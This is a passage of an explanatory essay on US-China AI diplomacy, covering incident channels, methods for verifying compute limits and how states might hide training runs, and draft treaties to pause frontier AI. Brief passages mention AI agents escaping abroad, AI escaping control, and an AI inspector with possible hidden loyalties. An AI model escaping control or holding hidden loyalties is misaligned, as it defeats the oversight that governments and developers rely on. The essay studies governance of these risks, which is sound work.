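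In another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024 on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither Washington nor Beijing has turned these red lines into binding rules.

It is harder to show that these meetings changed official policy. In an essay before the May 2026 summit, Xiao recommended better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions on safety testing. The governments agreed on an incident channel in September, and Bessent promised exchanges on testing in November. The timing is consistent with influence, but that summer's accidents gave both governments a strong reason to want a channel anyway. The unofficial talks may have mattered more because they kept people in contact during the two years between official rounds.

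### Do talks give cover for racing?

Sceptics can argue that talks let both governments look responsible while they carry on racing. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump publicly rejected "globalist regulation" and new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Officials can also cite ongoing talks as a reason to postpone stricter measures. And if a channel makes accidents less likely to cause a war, leaders may feel safer taking risks. The Chinese strategists make this argument about American forces.

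The cold war gives these sceptics some support. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when it agreed to the hotline in 1963, and about 40,000 in 1986. But the hotline was never meant to limit warheads, and both sides had more need to avoid a misunderstanding as their arsenals grew. The Center for American Progress argues that serious talks require self-interest, not trust. An accident at an American laboratory could harm China whether or not China is racing, so China has reason to want a warning.

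The sceptics are right that talks are no substitute for limits on dangerous development. But the channel itself has so far cost little and has not required either side to give up other protections, which weakens the case against it. Its value can also be judged by whether the governments publish the names of the responsible offices, hold drills, and report the next accident before the victim discovers it. If another company's agents escape abroad and the first warning comes from a journalist instead of a government, the sceptics will have been right about this channel.

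## Checking that a rival is keeping its word

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Governments would need it to find out whether a rival is secretly training a model it promised not to train, which a hotline for warning of accidents cannot show. In a trust dilemma, reliable checks could make restraint possible even between governments that distrust each other.

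In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. That effort had hardly begun by 2026, when IFP found that no verification technology was mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working in the field.

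### The declaration

Verification would start with chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Each state would declare how many advanced chips it has, where they are and what they are used for. A brief for the United Nations (2025) lists claims that inspectors might also want to check, such as whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, treats declared and undeclared chips as separate problems. Inspectors have to find out whether a state is using its declared chips within the rules and whether it has others. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq worked on a bomb in buildings it had not declared.

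Baker had earlier compared the two fields in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). In both, inspectors have to watch companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and count items with peaceful uses across a whole country. He thought that states would accept less burdensome checks for AI because they gave its dangers a lower priority, but that this might change as the dangers became more pressing.

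### Counting and visiting

Inspectors would count chips by comparing a country's declaration with manufacturers' records. If TSMC had shipped 1,000,000 processors to a country that declared 930,000 in use and 40,000 scrapped, the country would have to explain the other 30,000. This method misses smuggled chips and those a state makes secretly in its own factories. Serial numbers help only if someone checks them carefully. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers who expected an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

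*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to establish where chips are. Inspectors can check in person, which they could start doing immediately, or chips can report their own location by answering coded messages from computers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This method would reveal that a chip had moved from Malaysia to Beijing, but not what it was computing.

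Inspectors can also visit a data centre to check how it is wired and whether anyone has tampered with monitoring equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes visits to chip factories and AI developers as well. But the operator can change what the chips are doing once the inspectors leave.

### Power meters

Between inspections, an electricity meter can monitor a data center for large training runs. In each step of a run, thousands of chips first compute at high power and then exchange results, which uses less power. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's electricity use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Serving a model to customers doesn't produce this pattern.

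When a chip overheats or a network slows down, the pulse drifts, and a test for one fixed frequency loses it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a technique from sonar that follows a drifting signal. In five-minute samples, the technique detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator was not trying to hide, with false alarms in 1% of samples without such a run. It needed only two power readings a second.

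They then tried eight ways to disguise training. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step very widely. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. At a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, inspectors monitoring 1,000 honest data centres would still have about one false alarm a day to investigate.

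These results come from simulated power data, not from a working data centre, and other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues cite two other tests from 2026 that took readings at the chips. A probe clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Readings from the chip's own sensors gave 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest cases when the operator disguised them. An operator can also interfere with a chip's sensors more easily than with a sealed meter outside the building.

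### Recording traffic and repeating the work

Inspectors could learn more from the data entering and leaving the operator's computers. A recording device would compute a fingerprint of this traffic, a short code that does not reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it. Later, the inspectors would pick a few jobs at random. The operator would give the original inputs and the model to a secure computer, which would rerun those jobs and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

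Repeating a small sample of jobs can be enough to catch false declarations. If inspectors repeat one job in every 1,000, an operator who falsifies 1,000 jobs has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies 5,000 has a 99% chance. Inspectors would also have to add up the chip time that the declared jobs needed. If it came to only 60% of the time available, the operator could have used the rest for secret training without falsifying anything.

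According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the recorder would have to cover every link between the data centre and the outside world, and the operator must not be able to hide much information in the traffic. The design is for data centres that answer customers' questions, and it might slow their service. The paper leaves the repetition of jobs to other researchers. Additional recorders on the internal network could capture some of the numbers the chips exchange, which would make cheating harder.

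### Features inside the chip

Some leading chips already support confidential computing, which protects data while the chip works on it and can prove to an outsider which program is running. New features could record how much work a chip does, or stop it from running without a valid licence.

Harack and colleagues doubt that new verification features could be added to chips quickly. Nvidia and Huawei might have to help design them, and factories would then need several years to replace a meaningful share of existing chips. A rival would also worry that the chips had hidden functions, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip can be simpler, and both sides could build them together in older factories, perhaps after only months of concentrated work.

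### People and spies

Employees know things that monitoring equipment can't record, such as why a training run started and what the company plans to do next. In 1995, Iraq disclosed far more about its biological weapons after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could begin quickly, but employees may lie, be mistaken or fear punishment. Harack and colleagues consider such evidence too unreliable for an agreement to depend on, and would use it to support other methods.

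Intelligence agencies are best suited to finding undeclared sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with official timelines, permits and company announcements, and found inconsistencies. IFP would add infrared sensing, intercepted messages, spies and records of chip sales. These methods can show that a suspicious building uses a lot of power, but they seldom show what its chips are computing.

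The methods differ widely in readiness and cost:

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Usable now for new chips if manufacturers share records | Staff, and some commercial secrecy |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Staff, interruptions, and foreigners in sensitive buildings |
| Power meters | Tested in simulation | Cheap equipment, but many false alarms to investigate |
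| Recording traffic | Early designs | Equipment on every outside link, and perhaps slower service |
| Repeating samples of work | In research | Some computing power and a secure place to use it |
| Features inside chips | A few exist, but new ones would take years | Redesigning and replacing chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start quickly | Leaks of trade secrets, and danger to informants |
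| National intelligence | In use | Agencies may have to reveal sources to prove a violation |

Developing the missing equipment would cost little by the industry's standards. IFP estimates that an ideal set of chips for building and testing prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars. It also proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about small data centres and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. The results would be better evidence than simulations, because contestants, like real cheats, would look for weaknesses the designers had missed.

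### How big would a secret project have to be?

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The agreement depends on both countries declaring nearly all their compute. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. He thinks the remaining 1% or so would be too little for fast progress, although he calls the figure uncertain. *AI 2040* puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware at several billion dollars and estimates that it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

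A secret training run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the level at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a run, would need about 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days, or 80,000 for a year. This assumes each chip runs at 40% of its full 990 trillion operations a second, which gives about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 100-day run would draw roughly 410 megawatts and the year-long run roughly 110.

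*AI 2040* describes a hypothetical project that runs smuggled chips under a Chinese hydroelectric power station, where it could use electricity before the power reached the public grid. Getting the chips might not be the main obstacle, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Suppose that satellite images and power records leave 500 places that could hide the project, and that a treaty allows 50 surprise visits a year, chosen at random. The inspectors then have a 10% chance of finding it in one year, and only about a 3% chance during the 100 days of training. But if the site takes two years to build, their chance of finding it before training ends is about 21%. If better intelligence cut the list to 100 places, that chance would rise to 79%. Without better intelligence, they would need 250 visits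 a year to do as well.

Other detection methods make a cheat more likely to be caught. If a defector and a missing shipment of chips each had an independent 20% chance of exposing the project, the overall chance of discovery would rise from 21% to about 50%.

The project could also split its chips among ten smaller sites, each easier to hide. If the list of possible places grew to 2,000, 50 visits a year would have a 22% chance of finding at least one of the ten, more than twice the yearly chance for a single site. Splitting the project would lower the chance of discovery only if it made the list about ten times longer. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so the split might not slow training much.

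Nobody knows the true chances, but the example shows why detection depends so much on the months or years of construction. It also shows why an agreement would be safest if it began before a state had time to hide chips.

### Is 99% enough?

The world's total compute is growing fast, so even 1% of it can be a lot. AI 2040 estimates that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's relevant compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. Its middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, enough to finish the run in the example in about 20 days.

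Kokotajlo replies that the secret project should be compared with the declared ones. If it could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, companies with far more compute and no agreement restraining them could get there within months. This is a good argument that racing is more dangerous than an imperfect agreement. But the temptation to cheat remains, because the agreement holds back the declared projects while the secret one keeps going. Kokotajlo accepts that a small project could achieve a great deal over decades.

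The timetable is another weakness. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. By the plan's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman also argues that good technology would not remove the need for trust, because each side would still have to accept the other's first declaration, the monitoring equipment, and somebody's ruling on what counts as a violation.

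### Research that needs few chips

Better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute. If they cut the amount needed by two thirds every year, the 290,000 chips in the example would fall to about 97,000 after one year, 32,000 after two and 11,000 after three. Those 11,000 chips would draw about 15 megawatts, so inspectors would have to check many more buildings.

Governments could lower the limit on undeclared chips each year, but would eventually have to monitor ordinary university and company computers. They could also restrict research into more efficient training, but this research is much harder to detect because a researcher can test an idea on a few chips and memorize the result. Interviews might reveal a large programme, but probably not a small group that kept quiet.

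*AI 2040* proposes that developers publish all their frontier research so that rivals and independent scientists can notice dangerous work quickly. A secret project could also read this research and copy the methods, but not the chips. The paper would therefore restrict progress in algorithms much more tightly than the growth of declared compute. This works only if governments can enforce the limits on research.

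Inspectors may also find it harder to say what counts as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training a model and using it, as models improve by doing more computation while they answer. A declared data centre could produce millions of solved problems while appearing to serve customers, and a small secret site could then train a model on them. A trillion words of text would fit on one large disk, which a guard could easily miss.

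A ban on dangerous AI abilities would be even harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. There is no equally accepted way to tell in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Governments can therefore verify a limit on compute more easily, even though the abilities are what worry them.

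### When openness is a threat

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to keep its word. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. They found that this trade-off had undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear inspections, since American intelligence used the UN inspections there in the 1990s to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services.

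An inspector in a Chinese data centre might learn how a company trains its models or what the army uses them for. A complete list of data centres would also help an enemy choose targets for sabotage or missiles.

A hypothetical example illustrates Coe and Vaynman's point. Suppose that an agreement is worth 2 points to China and that inspections reduce its security by 5*x* points, where *x* is the openness of the inspection system, from 0 to 1. China will then accept an openness of at most 0.4. If America needs at least 0.6 to be confident that China is complying, no agreement is possible, although both want one. If new equipment gave the same assurance with half the loss of security, China would accept up to 0.8, and any level between 0.6 and 0.8 would suit both.

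Most proposed solutions are meant to prove as much while revealing less. American inspectors did this under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by X-raying canisters leaving a Soviet factory, so the Soviets did not have to open every one. For AI, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. Each side could submit secret data and tests, and the computers would release only the result. They also suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, and delaying some checks until the information is less useful to an enemy.

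IFP describes an AI inspector that would read a country's secret records, report only whether it had broken the agreement, and then erase its own memory. Both governments would first have to be sure that the system had no hidden loyalties and that nobody could trick it, and they do not yet have a way to confirm either.

Military data centres are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues consider housing them in movable containers, so that an inspector could examine the chips without learning where the army would later use them. Friedman would begin with limited access to declared civilian sites and expand the checks gradually. Both armies would find that easier to accept, but if military sites held 5% of a country's chips, exempting them would leave a gap five times as large as the 1% that AI 2040 warns about.

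## Agreements to slow or pause development

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a treaty to limit frontier AI, so researchers have written the detailed drafts. Some want a pause, meaning a temporary halt to advances in frontier capability, while others would let AI keep improving more slowly.

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would stop frontier development for as long as it remains dangerous, possibly for decades. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would allow slow progress under joint monitoring. The leader could also share its knowledge or profits to give those behind less reason to race.

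| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Sharing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs, large groups of chips, and research into better methods | The speed of AI progress | Racing by the laggard, or by all separate projects |
| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | The United States and China, then other countries with major AI programmes or a part in making chips | The leader and its likely rivals |
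| Answer to a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of compute added under the deal | Loss of the shared benefits |
| How it ends | When experts know how to build superintelligence safely | With superintelligence in about 2040 | No fixed end |

### A ban on large training runs

MIRI's draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use. Anyone could use up to 10²² operations without permission. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Larger runs would be illegal. The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a run, and a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train one further.

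The draft also gives countries 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break this rule by accident. A group of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

The draft treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across unmonitored sites, and faster AI chips, because such advances would undermine its limits on training. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling by two thirds a year, then after three years a legal training run could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

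The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. But a ban on work that can be done in secret does little unless someone checks compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat until 1992.

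Competitors may also move to whatever a treaty leaves out. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers scrapped dozens of their largest warships and limited the rest. They then competed in cruisers, which they built up to the permitted 10,000 tons each, until another treaty limited cruiser fleets in 1930. Companies that could not train larger models might similarly spend their money on getting better results from existing ones, for example by running them longer on each problem.

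MIRI's researchers judged in 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much by themselves to advance superintelligence. They warned that monitoring the use of models would become harder, or even impossible, if abilities kept improving before a treaty began. Coding agents have since become important in building AI, so a treaty that started now would require much closer monitoring of how people use existing models.

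### Plan A: slow, open and reversible

Plan A is a scenario showing what the AI Futures Project thinks governments should do. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody acted, but America and China reach a deal in 2029 and stop large-scale AI research for about six months. Research then resumes at a slower pace. When AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, the two countries pause again until 2040. Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

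The main safeguard in *AI 2040 transparency plan* is openness. Companies would keep their own research data centres, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure the centres logged all their activity. Anyone could buy computing time there and experiment on the newest models. The public could read nearly all the code and methods, but not the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

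The plan would protect the model weights by limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. A thief who bought all of that bandwidth would need about 12 days to send out a one-terabyte model. All outgoing data would also appear in a public database, so other people would have time to notice the theft.

Openness would make racing less profitable, because a company that discovered a better method would immediately have to share it with its competitors. But it would also help secret projects. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under full openness, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside guarded sites that published censored reports, and 14% if the researchers could not leave. The group still prefers openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

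In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to stop them from sharing such knowledge at all. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter limits if governments would support them.

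### Could the two countries undo it?

The AI Futures Project expects any treaty to end eventually, so it wants progress to be reversible. 80,000 Hours mentions kill switches that would let each country destroy compute the other had added under the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes another method, which the scenario calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips before they arrive. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed.

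Plan A relies heavily on this threat. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then building huge wooden structures to study it, which would make the fire spread much faster if it got in. Under Plan A, companies build many more data centres while AI is on the brink of improving itself, so if AI escaped control or the deal broke down, progress could be much faster than today's chips would allow. Davidson adds that a country could gain a sudden advantage by using all the published methods that the deal had banned.

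Destroying the compute would solve much of this problem if it worked, but a country might fail to destroy its chips in time, or destroy them because of a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, raises the more basic objection that each government could cripple the other's economy, yet the plan has no procedure for negotiating what to prohibit. Before agreeing, governments would want to know how they could settle a dispute over one Chinese experiment.

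A colleague who helped produce the scenario suggested almost the opposite, heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms keep improving. This colleague thinks that could often gain 15 to 30 years. Anyone who cheated would have less compute, but algorithms would improve faster.

The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would stop frontier AI from becoming more capable. It prefers Plan A because it thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and leave the world in another race. It accepts that Plan S would be better if the deal were stable and more capable models did little to help safety research.

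### Paying laggards not to race

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, suggests that a leader could share knowledge with laggards that agree not to race. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them to check that they are not building weapons.

The laggard described earlier shows how sharing benefits could work. It was sure to lose if it waited, but if it gambled on a risky system, it had a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose that losing is worth −0.6 on the same scale, where winning is worth 0 and a disaster −1. Gambling is then worth −0.1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or −0.4, which is better than the −0.6 from waiting. The laggard would wait if the leader promised it benefits for waiting that made up more than a third of this loss, for example by cutting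 it to −0.3.

Sharing technical knowledge could increase the compensation the leader has to offer. If it raised the laggard's chance of winning to 60%, with the same risk of disaster, gambling would be worth −0.28 to the laggard, and the leader would have to make up more than half of the loss. Shared technology can also be diverted from its intended use, as when India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The leader might therefore do better to share medicines, computing services or profits than the methods for building frontier AI.

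Giving away safety knowledge is a better option. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan considers a case in which both countries develop AI that surpasses human experts, and the follower remains dangerous even after the leader succeeds. In that case, the chance of catastrophe under one policy of slow development is 90%, but it falls to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety.

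Benefit sharing also helps in the 2013 race model. When five teams know nothing about anyone's capability, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 60%. A promise that made losing half as good as winning would lower *e* to 0.5 and the risk to 20%. The losers would have to believe the promise, so regular payments during development would work better than an assurance about what happens afterwards.

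Rivals could also merge their projects, since having fewer teams usually makes the race safer in that model. But a country that left a joint project could take much of its knowledge and continue alone. A single project would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it. MIRI's researchers suggest a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting their proposed ban, after researchers have learned much more about making AI safe.

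### Why a pause may run out

A pause can become harder to keep even if everyone obeys it. Gan points out that countries keep adding compute during a pause. A country that breaks the pause in its second year can therefore advance faster than one that breaks it at the start, leaving its rival less time to react before the gain becomes decisive.

In Gan's example, a leader halts when a follower is six months behind. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress came from learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If its own research speed is constant, the catch-up time in months is

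ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month. The other quantity, *u*, is the speed of that learning divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader halts. With *δ* = 0.133 and *u* = 3.9, the answer is about 12 months.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that broke out after one year would then catch up with the halted leader in 8.6 months, and one that broke out after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

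In a two-country game, each country gets 2.5 points if both pause AI research and 1 if both race. If one breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause needs monitoring. If the second country discovers the breach in time, it restarts its own research and both get 1. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, just under the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

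A shorter response window makes it more expensive to reach that 32%, since inspectors have to find the breakout sooner. If the window is *w* months, the monitoring costs each country about 10.3/*w* points. The pause is worth paying for only if

2.5 − 10.3/*w* ≥ 1

which means that *w* must be at least about 6.9 months.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
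|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can hold until month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If the countries also match and verify each other's safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and can hold until month 25.5.

In the model, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The model stops there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a party that cheated later would not have time to catch up before the pause ended. Doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

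These numbers are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs and took much of the rest from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so the model shows when a pause could hold but doesn't show that governments would choose one. The level of monitoring that removes the incentive to cheat would still fail to detect 68% of breakouts in time.

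Making a race more dangerous does not always make a pause easier to keep. When Gan uses the scenario's own risk estimates, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather keep pausing than race a rival that has cheated, so its threat to resume development is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

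Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so a pause could never begin at the original monitoring cost. America's current lead in compute might therefore make a pause easier to monitor now than after China's chip industry catches up.

The model also gives a reason to worry about Plan A's final pause, which is supposed to last five years while countries have much more compute than today. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, and MIRI's draft lets its council limit chip production. Plan A's openness makes cheating easier to detect but helps followers learn from the leader. In the model, halving the speed of that learning lengthens the initial window from 12 to 14.9 months.

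### Who goes first, and who joins

Rivals may both want an agreement but disagree on the order of the steps. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, America would have given up its bombs only once international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first and discuss inspections later. Each government would have had to trust the other through the most dangerous part of the process.

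A pause on AI would burden the two countries differently, because America has more compute to give up and China may fear letting inspectors in. MIRI's draft agreement gives both the same 120 days to declare their chips, and suggests starting with less demanding steps to build confidence. Each country could put a tenth of its chips under monitoring at a time, and stop after any step the other failed to match.

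Countries can agree to limit weapons even when relations between them are bad. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against those missiles. Less than three weeks earlier, American forces had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The two superpowers were still enemies, but each thought the limits would make it safer.

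America and China could start without other countries, but MIRI's researchers estimate that the next country would probably catch up with the frontier within a couple of years. Rodriguez and Cox explain that under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked on them. This avoids creating one powerful world regulator, but a weak national regulator could leave a gap in the system.

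Countries need a reason to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. Its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for alternatives, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. MIRI's draft would create a similar incentive by normally allowing chip sales between members and refusing them to non-members. America and China would both have to approve sales of chip-making machines, because otherwise a country could join, build its own chip industry and leave.

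Taiwan would need a special arrangement because China claims the island. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI's researchers suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Sanctions could put strong pressure on a small country that refused to stop, but America and China would be much harder to punish. The council in MIRI's draft treaty decides by consensus, so neither country could use it to act against the other, and each would have to enforce the treaty on its own. If sanctions failed, the draft would let members disrupt a dangerous project. That could start a war, and so could sabotage without a treaty, but with a treaty governments would at least know in advance which activities might provoke an attack.

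### What a slowdown could cost

Opponents say that a slowdown would delay cures and economic growth. If faster AI development would save 10 million lives a year, an agreement that delayed it by ten years would result in 100 million preventable deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the agreement would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.25 percentage points to save as many lives on average. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction, or that a pause would not make it safer, could reasonably reject such an agreement.

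Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Plan A keeps AI available and lets the economy grow while research slows. MIRI's treaty would have a higher economic cost because general-purpose models could hardly improve, although people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. MIRI's researchers admit that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and give up America's lead.

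An agreement could also give governments dangerous powers. MIRI's draft would concentrate chips in monitored buildings, track researchers, and perhaps let the council switch off chips remotely. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. MIRI's researchers reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. Plan A tries to avoid that concentration of control by letting several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. These replies are strongest for readers who expect superintelligence soon, since anyone who doubts that it is coming would see little benefit from the new surveillance.

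Changes of leadership may be the most immediate political difficulty. Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, three years after Barack Obama's government negotiated it. An AI agreement that lasted from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections. Xi would be 87 by the end of 2040, so China would probably have a new leader too.

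Approval by two thirds of the Senate would show broader American support, and a law could keep limits on companies even if a president withdrew from the treaty. Plan A would also discourage withdrawal, because a country that left could lose the data centres it had built under the deal. But Congress can repeal a law, and a leader who thought superintelligence was months away might give up those data centres to build it first.
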